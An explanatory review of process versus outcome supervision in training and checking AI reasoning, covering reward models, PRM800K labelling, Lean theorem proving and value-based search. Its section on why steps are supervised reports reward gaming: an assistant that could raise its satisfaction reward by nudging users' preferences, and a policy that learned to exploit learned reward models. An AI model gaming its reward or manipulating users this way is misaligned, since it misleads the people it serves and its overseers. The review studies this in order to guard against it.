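# Step-by-step supervision of AI and the choice of overall approach

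## Supervising the steps and supervising the result

In process supervision, a person or another model evaluates each step of an AI system's work separately, either to train the system or to check it. The usual alternative, outcome supervision, evaluates only the final result. Researchers first compared the two on school mathematics, where solutions divide naturally into lines and answers are easy to check. They now apply both to programs, web research and other long tasks. Even when every step has been checked and found correct, no one may have asked whether a different approach would have produced a better result.

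A literature review makes the gap easy to see. In a 2022 post the research organisation Ought sketched how someone might find out whether to take iron supplements: clarify the question, search for papers, keep the studies that are relevant, randomised and free of serious bias, then combine what remains into an answer. Imagine an AI assistant that does exactly this while a reviewer looks over each stage. The search terms are sensible, the exclusions follow the criteria and the averaging is right. The report concludes that supplements bring a small average benefit, and the reviewer finds nothing to correct. But suppose the trials mixed people who were short of iron with people who were not. An assistant that began by sorting participants by their iron levels would have found a large benefit for one group and none for the other, and would have advised the reader to get a blood test. That is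 a much better report from the same papers. The reviewer had no occasion to think of it, because sorting the participants was not among the steps on the desk. (Ought itself called its procedure "far from a great process".)

### The terms, on a small example

Hunter Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI illustrate step-by-step grading with a fraction problem in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023). The denominator of a fraction is 7 less than 3 times the numerator, and the fraction equals 2/5. What is the numerator? One solution runs:

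1. Call the numerator x. The denominator is then 3x − 7.
2. So x / (3x − 7) = 2/5.
3. Multiplying out gives 5x = 6x − 14.
4. Hence x = 14.

Each line is a *step*, a unit of work that someone can judge separately. For an AI agent, which acts on the world through software tools, a step is usually bigger. *Plug-and-Play Verifier for Decoupling Process Reward in Stabilizing Long-Horizon Agentic Reasoning* (2026) treats a complete response from the model as one action, whether it contains reasoning, a tool call or the final answer.

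The *route*, or approach, is the overall way of tackling the task, and it determines what kind of steps follow. Here the route is algebra. Another route is to list the fractions equal to 2/5 (2/5, 4/10, 6/15 and so on), testing each denominator until 14/35 fits. That takes seven tests and a concluding line. Both routes reach 14, so the choice between them makes only a small difference in time. In the iron review, however, the choice of route changed what the reader learned.

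The model that writes the lines is called the *policy*, or generator. Suppose it mistakenly writes 5x = 6x − 7 on line 3 and concludes that x = 7. Outcome supervision marks the whole attempt wrong, while process supervision grades each line and so locates the mistake on line 3.

People cannot grade every solution a model writes during training, so developers train a second model to do the grading. An *outcome reward model* (ORM) predicts whether a whole solution ends in the right result, while a *process reward model* (PRM) scores each step. Developers mainly use these scores in reinforcement learning, where they adjust the policy to produce more high-scoring work, and in *best-of-N*, where they leave the policy unchanged, have it write N complete solutions to the same problem, and keep the one with the highest score. The usual baseline for best-of-N is majority voting, which takes the most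 common final answer and needs no scorer.

### Why supervise steps at all

The simplest reason is that step feedback shows where the errors are. If the only feedback on the fraction problem is "wrong," the model gets no indication of which of the four lines to change. Most attempts at hard problems contain a mistake somewhere, so another "wrong" adds little information. Lightman and colleagues think this explains most of the advantage they measured for process supervision.

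Some tasks also have no outcome that anyone can observe in time to grade the work. Ought had in mind forecasts over decades, the long-term consequences of vaccines, and AI policy. A supervisor can't wait thirty years to grade a forecast, but can judge today whether each inference in it is reasonable. This works only if someone can divide the task into short pieces that make sense on their own, and Ought regarded that division as the fundamental problem in building such systems.

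A system that learns from a measure of success may also game it, raising the measure without doing the job. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, give the example of an assistant rewarded for the satisfaction its users report. It could increase its reward by nudging users towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. If a supervisor instead rates each action on its own, the later change in users' preferences adds nothing to the reward for the nudge, so training no longer encourages nudging, though nothing forbids it.

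A drawback of supervising the steps is that supervisors have to understand the work. Uesato and colleagues give the example of computer chip layout, where a supervisor of outcomes can measure power consumption and area, while a supervisor of process needs detailed knowledge of how to design a chip. Such a supervisor will probably also be most comfortable with the design methods they already know, which could lead them to reject a good but unfamiliar approach.

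### Ought's spectrum

Ought placed machine learning systems on a spectrum from process-based to outcome-based. Process-based systems divide a task in a way people can understand and are supervised directly on their reasoning steps. Outcome-based systems learn end to end and are supervised on their final results.

MuZero, DeepMind's program for Go, chess and shogi, is at the outcome end. Some of its components look meaningful, such as the one that maps a state and an action to the next state, but training tunes all the components jointly for reward, so they need not represent anything a person would recognise. Ought's example for the process end was the James Webb Space Telescope. Engineers had no record of similar earlier telescopes to rely on, but they expected it to work because they understood the plan and the modules.

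Most real systems fall somewhere between process-based and outcome-based supervision, and Ought's example of a business adviser illustrates the range. An outcome-based adviser learns from returns which trades, launches and hires look good in hindsight. A process-based adviser imitates decisions that look good to a human supervisor beforehand, a judgement called foresight approval in this report. An adviser between the two starts from decisions that people approve in advance, then uses a predictor of long-term results to choose among several that look about equally good, a choice the purely process-based adviser has no separate way to make.

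Ought preferred process-based systems but did not expect them to become the norm by default. It argued that developers can almost always do better on any single measure by training the whole system end to end, as they already did in image recognition and language processing. It hoped that a process-based system might protect itself by rejecting changes that blur the roles of its parts. A commenter on the forum version of the post doubted that the people running the system would add such a rule, since they would be under strong pressure to optimise for the outcome.

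### Two founding experiments

Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind ran the first comprehensive comparison on a language task. They used GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems with whole-number answers, and a language model with 70 billion parameters. For outcome supervision, the model wrote many solutions to each training problem and learned from those that reached the right answer. For process supervision, it learned to imitate full solutions written by people. At test time, each model wrote 96 solutions per problem, and the researchers selected one by majority vote or with the help of a reward model.

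The researchers measured final-answer error and trace error. Final-answer error is the share of the 1,319 test problems that the model answered incorrectly. Trace error is the share of correctly answered problems whose reasoning contained at least one wrong step. Human annotators estimated trace error from 200 problems per model.

| Training | Selection among 96 solutions | Final-answer error | Trace error |
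|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers only | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitation of human steps | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Final answers only | ORM | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Imitation of human steps | ORM | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Imitation of human steps | PRM | 14.1% | 3.5% |

Models trained with the two kinds of supervision were nearly equal in how often they got the right answer, but the quality of their reasoning differed widely. In one solution, the model was asked how many face masks a man uses every two days. It correctly found that he uses six a day, then stated that there are two days in a day and multiplied by two to get the correct answer, 12. Outcome supervision would not penalize this solution, because it checks only the final answer. It also needs much less human input, since a final answer takes one to four tokens (word fragments) per question and a written solution takes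 hundreds.

The trace error rates are rough. The 19.8% figure would be 7.9% if both annotators had to see a mistake and 31.7% if only one did. The comparison also cannot separate the effect of good steps from the effect of good routes, because a model that imitates human solutions learns the writers' choice of route along with their steps. And the ORM behaved rather like a step checker. Its scores agreed with the human step labels 85% of the time, but with the outcome labels it had trained on only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspected that recognising a correct step is easier than computing the answer, and warned that the pattern may not hold outside mathematics, where bad steps do not always spoil the result.

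Lightman and colleagues studied the question the following year with a stronger model, harder problems and far more step labels. The problems came from MATH, a collection of competition mathematics. Human labellers graded about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions, stopping at the first incorrect step in each. The researchers trained the PRM on these labels and the ORM on a separate, much larger set of solutions, mostly graded by an automatic check of the final answer. A fixed generator then wrote 1,860 solutions to each of 500 test problems, and each method picked one solution per problem from the same pool.

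The PRM's pick was right on 78.2% of the problems, compared with 72.4% for the ORM's and 69.6% for the majority vote's. The PRM's lead grew as the pool of solutions grew. Because the two reward models had learned from different data, the researchers also ran a smaller experiment in which the large PRM replaced the human labellers and every scorer trained on the same solutions. Step feedback still gave better results at every quantity of data they tried. They think Uesato and colleagues found a near tie because that study used few step labels. Their own curves are consistent with this explanation, since a small amount of process supervision does about as well as a large amount of outcome supervision.

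The result mattered for AI safety because of the alignment tax, the loss of performance that comes with a safer method. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023) reported that process supervision, which OpenAI considered safer, had a negative alignment tax because it also scored higher. It limited the claim to "at least in the math domain" and said that nobody knew how far the result would apply beyond math.

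### How developers use the two kinds of feedback now

The next large advance in mathematical reasoning came from supervising outcomes. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek described a model that learned to reason through reinforcement learning, with equally weighted rewards for correct formatting and for final answers that passed automatic checks. After further training, the model solved 97.3% of the problems in MATH-500, the test set Lightman and colleagues had used, with one attempt at each. DeepSeek left learned reward models, both ORMs and PRMs, out of the reasoning training because the policy learned to exploit them. It had tried PRMs early on but, according to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), gave them up partly because steps in general reasoning are hard to define and judge.

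That remains the broad pattern where an exact check exists. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes reinforcement learning on checkable results as the strong foundation in mathematics and code, with learned reward models, written rubrics and model judges used elsewhere. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) infers from OpenAI's published research that the company's o1 and o3 models learned partly from process reward models, but notes that OpenAI has not disclosed how it trained them.

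Researchers still use step feedback. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports that PRMs are used in mathematics, code, robotics and agents, both to choose among finished solutions and to steer a search. *Nanbeige4.2-3B* (2026) describes a compact model for agent tasks, trained with a combination of outcome rewards and rubric scores for each turn, which cover qualities such as the accuracy of tool calls. Small models in particular may still gain from step feedback. In *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026), a small model that started at 33.1% on GSM8K reached 63.7% after training on process rewards alone and 53.8% after training on outcome rewards alone.

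Step checkers have also become easier to build. In *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026) trained one on 3,200 solutions without step labels. They rewarded it only for correctly predicting whether each solution was right, and it learned to find the faulty steps. It scored 85.2 on ProcessBench, a test of locating the first error in a mathematical solution, ahead of much larger models that were only prompted. Agent tasks were harder, and the same training raised accuracy at finding the first error in them from 43.7% to 49.1%.

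### What best-of-N compares

Process supervision can also compare alternatives. Best-of-N with a PRM compares complete solutions, 1,860 at a time in Lightman and colleagues' main experiment, and some of those solutions may well take different routes. In early trials, Uesato and colleagues found that ranking the candidates for each next step gave a final-answer error one to two percentage points higher than ranking whole solutions. The quality the scorer uses to compare solutions matters more than whether it compares them.

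Lightman and colleagues defined a solution's score as the probability that every step is correct, which they computed by multiplying the probabilities for each step. If the PRM gives every line in the earlier fraction problem a 98% chance of being right, the four lines of algebra score 0.98⁴, or about 0.92, and the eight lines of trial and error score 0.98⁸, or about 0.85. The algebra scores higher only because it has fewer lines that could be wrong.

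Choosing the solution least likely to contain a mistake is sensible when a problem has a single right answer, because a solution without mistakes ends in that answer and no correct answer is better than another. But reports and programs can differ in quality even when they contain no mistakes. One iron review can be far more useful than another, for example, and a scorer that estimates the chance of a mistake doesn't measure that difference. *QUEST* (2026), a system for training research agents, rewards the agent on open-ended tasks according to how its finished response compares with a reference response. This measures relative quality directly, but only against one other response and only once both are finished.

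## What it means to call a step sound

A step is *sound* if it is correct given what came before it. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2026) defines the opposite, an erroneous step, as one whose conclusion is false or does not follow from the preceding context. In the fraction problem, the line 5x = 6x − 14 is sound because it follows from the line above it and is true of the fraction.

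A supervisor may also want to know whether a step is *useful*, meaning that it brings the model closer to a solution, and whether it has *comparative merit*, meaning that it is better than what the model could have done instead. Suppose that after writing x / (3x − 7) = 2/5, the model multiplies both sides by 10 and gets 10x / (3x − 7) = 4. This step is correct but not useful, because the problem is no closer to being solved. Multiplying out to get 5x = 6x − 14 is both correct and useful, because it leaves only one line to write. The supervisor can't judge from either line whether algebra was a better choice than listing the fractions equal to 2/5, because that requires a comparison with the list, which nobody has written.

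A supervisor can judge a step's soundness from the problem and the solution so far. Judging its usefulness also requires some idea of how much work remains. To judge its comparative merit, the supervisor also needs some idea of how much work would remain on at least one other route.

People who write about PRMs often don't distinguish soundness from usefulness. For example, the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduces a PRM as a model that estimates whether a step is "useful or correct", then gives a formula for the probability that the step is correct.

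### The PRM800K rules

PRM800K is the collection of step labels that OpenAI gathered for *Let's Verify Step by Step* and released. Its labelling rules cover more than soundness. Labellers rated each step positive, neutral or negative, which their instructions called Great, Okay and Bad. A neutral step is correct, reasonable, appropriate in context and easy to verify. A positive step is all of these and also makes progress towards the solution. Every other step is negative.

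A negative rating doesn't always mean that a step is unsound. The instructions told labellers to spend no more than about 30 seconds verifying a statement, and to mark it Bad if they felt they needed pencil and paper. They could look up a theorem, but had to mark the step Bad if a quick search didn't find it. A correct solution that takes large leaps or relies on an obscure result could therefore have steps marked Bad only because they were hard to check.

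The instructions illustrate progress with the problem of finding the last digit of 2 to the power 10,000. A model might begin by listing 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and so on, noting each last digit. The first few lines are Great because they help the reader understand the problem. If the list continues, the labeller should switch to Okay somewhere between the sixth and the tenth power, because the model is putting off the important observation that the last digits repeat. The problem also has a shorter solution. Since 2⁴ is 16, the number is 16 to the power 2,500, and every power of 16 ends in 6. A labeller could rate the opening lines Great without thinking of the shorter solution.

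The rules allow a step to be rated Great even if it takes the solution in a direction that ultimately fails, provided that a smart person might reasonably try it and the failure isn't obvious yet. A step is Bad if it leads into an immediately obvious dead end or makes the solution go in circles. OpenAI had a good reason for this rule, since it wanted the model to learn how to recover from attempts that don't work out.

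OpenAI gave labellers the correct final answer but no reference solution, to avoid biasing them towards one approach. This protected unusual solutions, which labellers might otherwise have marked down for departing from the standard method. It also left labellers without the most obvious alternative solution to compare against.

One labelled solution in the released data shows how little attention the choice of approach received. The problem is to find the greatest common factor of 20! and 200,000. The model first restated the problem, then proposed factoring both numbers into primes and looking for the common ones. That second sentence set the approach for the rest of the solution, but the labeller rated it neutral, the same as the restatement. The first negative rating went to the next line, where the model factored 200,000 incorrectly.

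The table sets out what these rules imply for different kinds of bad route.

| Weakness of the route | Rating under the instructions | Does the rating reveal the weakness? |
|---|---|---|
| It reaches an obvious dead end or goes in circles | Bad | Yes |
| It stalls, repeating reasonable things | Okay | Yes, if Okay and Great stay separate |
| It leads nowhere, but not obviously | Possibly Great | No |
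| It works, but a much better route exists | Great | No |

### What happened in phase 1

OpenAI collected the labels in two phases and had trouble with usefulness in the first. In phase 1, which produced about 40,000 labels, labellers saw several candidates for each next step and rated them all. If every candidate was negative, they could write their own step. The solution then continued from a randomly chosen positive step, or from a neutral one if none was positive.

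Lightman and colleagues report that solutions often got stuck in endless runs of neutral steps that "said reasonable things but made frustratingly slow progress towards a solution". Each of these steps had been judged correct and reasonable, so a procedure that accepts every such step can continue indefinitely without solving the problem.

In phase 2, the generator wrote whole solutions in advance and labellers stopped at the first negative step. This prevented the endless wandering, since a labeller going through a finished solution must reach either a mistake or the end. But the improvement came from having complete solutions to label, and the labellers were no better placed to judge how promising a direction was. The researchers also chose solutions that looked convincing but had wrong answers, so only 13.2% of phase 2 solutions ended correctly. Even so, 74.1% of the labelled steps were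 correct. (Stopping at the first error raises this figure, because it leaves out whatever came after the mistake.)

Phase 1 is also where PRM800K came closest to comparing alternatives, because labellers could see several at once. The released instructions even let them consider the other suggestions on the screen when choosing between Great and Okay. But these suggestions were only for the next step, many were repetitive, and nobody followed each one to its end to see which turned out best.

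### From step labels to a score

To rank whole solutions, Lightman and colleagues tried combining the step scores by multiplying them and by taking the lowest one. With each method, they tried counting neutral steps as positive and as negative. The four combinations picked a right answer on 77.4% to 78.2% of the 500 test problems, a spread of only four problems. Multiplying the scores and counting neutral steps as positive did best, so they used that throughout.

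With this choice, the score no longer distinguishes a useful step from one that is merely sound. The labellers had recorded the difference, and dropping it did no measurable harm. That is unsurprising for problems with a single right answer, but it provides little evidence about tasks such as the iron review.

Multiplication also has side effects. Suppose one solution consists of twelve plodding steps, each with a 99.5% chance of being correct, and another consists of four bolder steps at 98% each:

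- Plodding: 0.995¹² ≈ 0.94
- Bold: 0.98⁴ ≈ 0.92

The plodding solution scores higher although it is three times as long. It would still win with sixteen steps, but would lose with seventeen or more. *Let's Verify Step by Step* acknowledges that multiplying the step scores creates a slight bias against solutions with more steps. Using the lowest step score instead removes that bias, but the plodding solution then wins at any length, by 0.995 to 0.98. Under both rules the ranking depends on the score the PRM gives each step, and it is likely to give the highest scores to steps that are easy to check. If neither solution contains a mistake, the ranking is unrelated to which is better.

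The same preference can affect training. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* defines the reward for a step as the logarithm of the probability that it is correct. The sum of these logarithms is the logarithm of the product of the probabilities, so the plodding solution gets a total reward of about −0.06 and the bold one about −0.08. Training on this reward therefore encourages a policy to write steps that the PRM is likely to score highly.

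### A step checker that makes no mistakes

Formal mathematics offers a way to test whether these problems come from imperfect graders and would be solved by a good enough step checker. Lean is a proof assistant, a program that checks proofs written in a precise formal language. A proof starts with a goal, the statement to be proved. The prover, a person or a model, applies commands called *tactics*, each of which closes a goal or replaces it with new ones. The proof is complete when no goals remain.

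Lean checks only whether a step is sound. Kim and Yun (2026) explain in *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* that a tactic raising no error is a verified reasoning step even if it does nothing to close the proof. A prover could swap the two sides of an addition, swap them back, and repeat this forever, and Lean would accept every step.

A proof search can take only sound steps and still fail to find a proof. In *LeanProgress*, George, Huang and colleagues (2025) ran a standard search on theorems from Mathlib, Lean's main library. A model suggests tactics, the search keeps those that Lean accepts, and it extends whichever partial proof the model considers most likely. The search proved 41.4% of the theorems within the two-minute limit. The other 58.6% also have proofs in the library, but the search built only partial proofs of them in that time, all made of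 sound steps.

Three studies from 2026 describe how automated proof attempts fail. *Understanding and Improving Automated Proof Synthesis for Interactive Theorem Provers* (2026) reports that failed searches use many more tactic attempts than successful ones, largely because models are overconfident in tactics that cause errors or produce redundant proof states. *MathAdv* (2026) found failed proofs in which the model repeated itself without progress or chose a valid command that could not establish the current claim. It concluded that provers need to get better at recognising whether a step makes progress. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) describes a model that keeps trying tactics within one strategy and never explores a more successful direction.

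Developers can make up for much of this with repeated attempts. PutnamBench is a set of 672 university competition problems written in Lean. *Pythagoras-Prover* (2026) describes a system that writes complete proofs from scratch, over and over, and has Lean check each one. It solved 59 of the problems with 64 attempts at each, and 93 with 2,048 attempts. Thirty-two times as many attempts brought 34 more solutions. (Many of the failed attempts will have contained errors, so these figures do not isolate proofs that were sound but led nowhere.)

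Stronger systems do far better on the same problems. The January 2026 leaderboard in *A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving* (2026) ranks Aleph Prover first, with 668 of the 672 solved at an average cost of $68. With spending capped at $100 instead of $1,400, it solved 500. *MerLean-Prover* (2026) reports a system that solved all twelve problems from the 2025 Putnam competition. On a harder set, it solved 10 of 23, averaging $118 and about two hours per solved problem. Provers can therefore succeed under perfect step checking, which gives them a reliable way to reject errors, but they still have to find a proof, and that can take a lot of computing.

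The same difficulty arises in ordinary mathematics. Lightman and colleagues include the problem of simplifying tan 100° + 4 sin 100°, which their generator solved in about 0.1% of its attempts. They explain that most attempts failed because it is hard to choose which trigonometric identities help. Every standard identity is true, so a step checker would accept any of them. The PRM did recognise a correct solution once the generator had produced one, but at that success rate, 1,860 attempts would contain only about two correct solutions.

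### Measuring progress in Lean

If soundness isn't enough to guide a prover, one option is to add a measure of progress. *Leanabell-Prover-V2* (2025) uses a simple one, based on the number of open goals before and after each tactic:

progress = max(0, 1 − goals after / goals before)

A tactic that closes the only open goal scores 1, and one that closes one of two goals scores 0.5. A tactic that splits one goal into two easier ones scores 0, the same as a tactic that does nothing. Dividing a problem into cases is often the main idea of a proof, so this measure can miss the most important step.

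George and colleagues instead trained a small language model to estimate progress by predicting how many steps remained at each point in a proof. They trained it on successful proofs, keeping only the shortest one found for each theorem. It predicted the exact number 75.8% of the time. Its accuracy fell to 62.5% without access to the tactics already used, which the researchers think is because earlier tactics reveal the proof's overall strategy.

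They then used the prediction to guide the search. When they weighted predicted progress at 20% and the original likelihood score at 80%, the share of theorems proved rose from 41.4% to 45.2%. When they used predicted progress alone, it fell to 18.5%. One likely reason is that the model was trained only on successful proofs, so it could predict that a dead end was only a few steps from a finished proof.

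Kim and Yun used Lean's verdicts as rewards in training. Every tactic in a finished proof received 1. In a failed proof, the sound tactics before the first error received −0.05, and everything from the error onwards received −0.1. The reward for a sound step therefore depended partly on whether the whole proof succeeded. They tested the models on MiniF2F, a set of formal competition problems, with 64 attempts at each. One model, STP-Lean, solved 56.7% before this training, 56.8% after training on the tactic rewards alone, and 59.2% when the researchers added a separate reward for completing the proof. They attribute the difference to the lack of a global objective in the tactic rewards. A second model reached 57.8% with or without the additional reward.

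### What recent PRMs learn to predict

Many recent PRMs learn from labels that record only the position of the first error, because later steps can be hard to label. In the faulty version of the fraction problem, the model writes 5x = 6x − 7 and concludes that x = 7. The conclusion follows from the line before it but is false, so it isn't clear whether a labeller should call that step correct. Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, stop at the first error because correctness may become ambiguous after it. Jia and colleagues do much the same by labelling each partial solution as a whole, so that once it contains an error, every extension of it counts as erroneous too. A full solution is then correct if and only if every step is correct.

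This makes the labels more precise but removes the middle category. Potato's *Process Supervision (PRM Labeling)*, the documentation for an annotation tool, notes that the tool's first-error mode disables the neutral button because it has no place for a neutral judgement. A step that is sound but unhelpful gets the same label as a step that solves the problem, and two solutions without errors get identical labels even if they took different routes.

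Several papers, including *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026), instead define a step's quality as the chance of reaching a correct answer from that point, which the next section discusses. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) lists other definitions, including a method that ranks steps within the same solution against one another and so does not compare alternatives.

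*SCOPE-RL* (2026) labels usefulness directly. Once an automatic check has confirmed the final answer, a language model sorts the steps into five categories. The categories include useful steps, which make real progress, mechanical steps, which carry out correct but routine computation, and reversions, which needlessly go back on correct reasoning. These labels can identify a solution that wanders, but not one that efficiently follows a poor overall approach.

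Of these systems, GPRM, the Global Perspective Process Reward Model, considers the most of a solution when judging a step. Zhang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *GPRM*, argue that most PRMs judge a step too locally because they use only the problem and the text up to that step. Such a PRM may mark an odd-looking detour as the first error even if later steps show that it was necessary. GPRM uses the earlier steps with its own verdicts on them, the current step, and everything that follows. It checks whether the step agrees with what came before, whether later steps make reasonable use of it, whether it is valid in itself, and whether it still serves the original problem.

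Without the later steps, the system's score on ProcessBench, the test of locating first errors, fell from 72.3 to 56.3. Removing the check on whether a step still serves the problem lowered the score by 7.6 points. With these checks, GPRM goes beyond strict soundness, because it can count a step as incorrect for drifting away from the question, even if everything in the step is true.

But GPRM still examines one solution at a time, and its final verdict on each step is either correct or incorrect. Zhang and colleagues also used it to guide a search with eight candidates for each next step. Because GPRM judges a step using what follows it, the system first extended every candidate into a complete solution. This used 72% more tokens and raised average accuracy on six mathematics tests from 48.6% to 55.0%. The search compares the candidates on whether their steps look correct. If two of the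 eight completions took different routes and neither contained a mistake, the right verdict on every step of both would be "correct", even if one route was much better.

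## How a sound step differs from a useful one

Most of the step labels in the previous section record whether a step is correct, but developers also train many PRMs to predict whether a partial solution will reach the right answer. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* distinguishes these PRMs from step judges, which look for local errors. The two kinds of score nearly always agree on some tasks but often disagree on others.

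### A puzzle where correct steps can lose

In the Game of 24, a player gets four numbers and must make 24 from them by adding, subtracting, multiplying and dividing, using each number exactly once. Each step replaces two numbers with the result of combining them, so a solution takes three steps.

Suppose a player has to make 24 from 4, 9, 10 and 13. The player could start with 13 − 9 = 4, which leaves 4, 4 and 10. Then 10 − 4 = 6, and 4 × 6 = 24. The player could also start with 4 + 9 = 13. This arithmetic is also correct, but it leaves 10, 13 and 13, which cannot make 24. A step checker would accept both openings. After the second opening, it would also accept two more correct calculations, and the player would still lose.

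Language models used to make this mistake often. In *Tree of Thoughts*, Yao, Yu and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-4 on 100 fairly hard games. When it wrote out its steps, only 4% of its attempts succeeded, and about 60% had already failed after the first step. The researchers then had GPT-4 propose several next steps, rate the numbers left after each one as "sure", "maybe" or "impossible", and continue from the best five. GPT-4 solved 74% of the games this way, and 45% when it continued from only the best option at each step.

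### Value and progress

Let s be the partial solution so far and a the next step. For a given policy:

- V(s) is the chance that the policy reaches the right answer from s.
- Q(s, a) is the chance that it does so after taking step a.
- A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s) is the change that the step brings about.

V is the *value* before the step, and Q is the value after it. A is the *progress*, which researchers in reinforcement learning call the advantage. If results vary in quality instead of being just right or wrong, the expected quality of the result replaces the chance of success.

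Suppose a weak policy opens with 13 − 9 = 4 one time in six and wins 60% of those games. It never wins after any other opening. Its chance of success before the first step is therefore 0.60 / 6, or 0.10.

| First step | Correct? | Value before (V) | Value after (Q) | Progress (A) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 − 9 = 4 | Yes | 0.10 | 0.60 | +0.50 |
| 4 + 9 = 13 | Yes | 0.10 | 0 | −0.10 |

Progress compares a step with what the same policy does on average. If you weight each opening by how often the policy chooses it, the progress figures add up to zero (one sixth of +0.50 plus five sixths of −0.10). A positive figure therefore means that a step is better than the policy's average, but there may be a much better step that the policy rarely or never tries.

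The progress figures for all the steps in a solution add up to the final result minus the starting value. In this game every winning solution has total progress of 1 − 0.10 = 0.90, whichever route it takes. Progress can therefore help a policy find a right answer, but it can't rank two routes that both succeed unless the measure of success also reflects how good their results are. (The next section defines regret, which compares a route with the best one available.)

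### How developers label value

Developers usually estimate a step's value by sampling. In *Math-Shepherd*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) had a model, the *completer*, continue from each step several times, and checked each final answer automatically. They defined a soft label, which is the share of completions that reach the right answer, and a hard label, which is 1 if any completion does and 0 otherwise. If three of eight completions are right, the soft label is 0.375 and the hard label is 1.

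Math-Shepherd labelled about 440,000 solutions to GSM8K and MATH problems without human step labels, using eight completions per step. To check the method, human annotators labelled 160 GSM8K steps. With four completions per step from a 70-billion-parameter model, the hard labels agreed with the human ones 86% of the time.

Adding more completions made the hard labels less accurate, because a completer sometimes recovers from a wrong step. If each completion has a 5% chance of recovering, the chance that at least one succeeds is 19% with four completions and 96% with 64. The soft labels came closer to the human ones as the number of completions grew.

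Human labels show the same mismatch. *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025) looked at 1,000 steps from PRM800K and found that some steps people had marked incorrect still led to a right answer in at least one completion. The value labels for these steps may still be correct, because a model can make a slip and fix it later, or write something false that doesn't affect the answer, such as the claim in the face mask problem that there are two days in a day. An unsound step can therefore have a high value, just as the sound step 4 + 9 = 13 has a value of zero.

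Sampled labels are also noisy. If the true chance of success is 50%, an estimate from eight completions has a standard deviation of about 18 percentage points. Progress is the difference between two such estimates, so its standard deviation is about 25 points. With so few completions, a step that doesn't change the chance of success can easily look like a large advance or a serious mistake.

*Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* deals with this noise by training a PRM to give both an estimate and a prediction of how reliable that estimate is. Using both to choose among 16 solutions raised average accuracy across four sets of problems by 1.3 to 3.4 percentage points over a standard PRM, depending on the underlying model.

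### Correctness and value as guides to a search

Yu, Gao and Wang (2023), in *OVM, Outcome-supervised Value Models for Planning in Mathematical Reasoning*, compared correctness and value directly. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to play the Game of 24 and had it write 100 solutions to each of 900 games. They then trained three scorers on these 90,000 solutions, using different labels for the steps:

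- *Correctness:* a step gets 1 if its calculation is right and it uses only the numbers available.
- *Correctness and usefulness:* a step gets 1 only if it belongs to one of the winning solutions, which a program had listed in full.
- *Final answer:* every step in a solution gets 1 if that solution reached 24, and 0 if it didn't.

A scorer can learn a first step's value from final-answer labels because the same step appears in many solutions. Each label seems crude on its own, since a good first step gets 0 whenever the model makes a mistake later. But if 50 solutions open with 13 − 9 = 4 and 30 of them reach the correct answer, the prediction with the smallest squared error is 0.6, which is that step's value. Yu and colleagues proved this in general and called the resulting scorer an outcome-supervised value model, or OVM.

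They did the same with GSM8K, the grade-school word problems, except that GPT-4 labelled the steps as correct, incorrect or unnecessary. Unnecessary steps, which are logically valid but don't help, counted as 1 for the correctness scorer and 0 for the correctness-and-usefulness scorer.

Each scorer then guided a search. The model wrote 20 candidates for each step, the search kept those the scorer rated highest, and the model continued from them. When the search kept all 20, the scorer only chose among complete solutions at the end. When it kept only one, the scorer chose every step. The table shows the percentage of problems solved.

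| Partial solutions kept | Game of 24: correctness | Game of 24: correctness and usefulness | Game of 24: final answer | GSM8K: correctness | GSM8K: correctness and usefulness | GSM8K: final answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 60.3 | 61.7 | 65.3 | 66.4 | 66.6 | 65.5 |
| 10 | 53.3 | 68.7 | 72.3 | 69.4 | 69.6 | 69.0 |
| 5 | 27.7 | 73.3 | 78.0 | 69.6 | 71.3 | 68.9 |
| 2 | 9.7 | 78.7 | 76.0 | 68.4 | 69.2 | 67.8 |
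| 1 | 6.0 | 72.7 | 76.7 | 66.8 | 67.4 | 55.9 |

In the Game of 24, the search did worse the more it relied on correctness scores. When it kept one partial solution and used 20 candidates per step, it solved 6.0% of the games, fewer than the 11% that the model solved without any search. With 100 candidates per step, it solved 4.7%. Under the same conditions, the search guided by the final-answer scorer solved 76.7% with 20 candidates and 84.3% with 100.

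The correctness scorer was much better at choosing among complete solutions. It found a winning one in 60.3% of games when choosing from 20, and in 93.3% when choosing from 100. This is probably because a bad route eventually leads to an error that the scorer can detect. For example, a player left with 10, 13 and 13 can only claim to have made 24 by writing something false. But by then, a search that keeps only one partial solution has no alternative left.

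On GSM8K, scoring for correctness worked about as well as scoring for value in most settings, and better when the search kept only one partial solution. Yu and colleagues suggest that they had too little training data for a task this complex, and that step labels make better use of limited data. But the scorers trained on step labels needed about 2.6 million step annotations, while the final-answer scorer needed only the 7,473 answers that came with the questions.

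### When checking correctness is enough

Yu and colleagues explain the difference between the two tasks by how often labels for correctness alone matched labels for both correctness and usefulness. They matched for 98.6% of steps in GSM8K and 56.9% in the Game of 24. Every step in a winning solution is also correct, so the other 43.1% of the model's steps in the Game of 24 were correct but led nowhere. In GSM8K, the other 1.4% were steps that GPT-4 called unnecessary.

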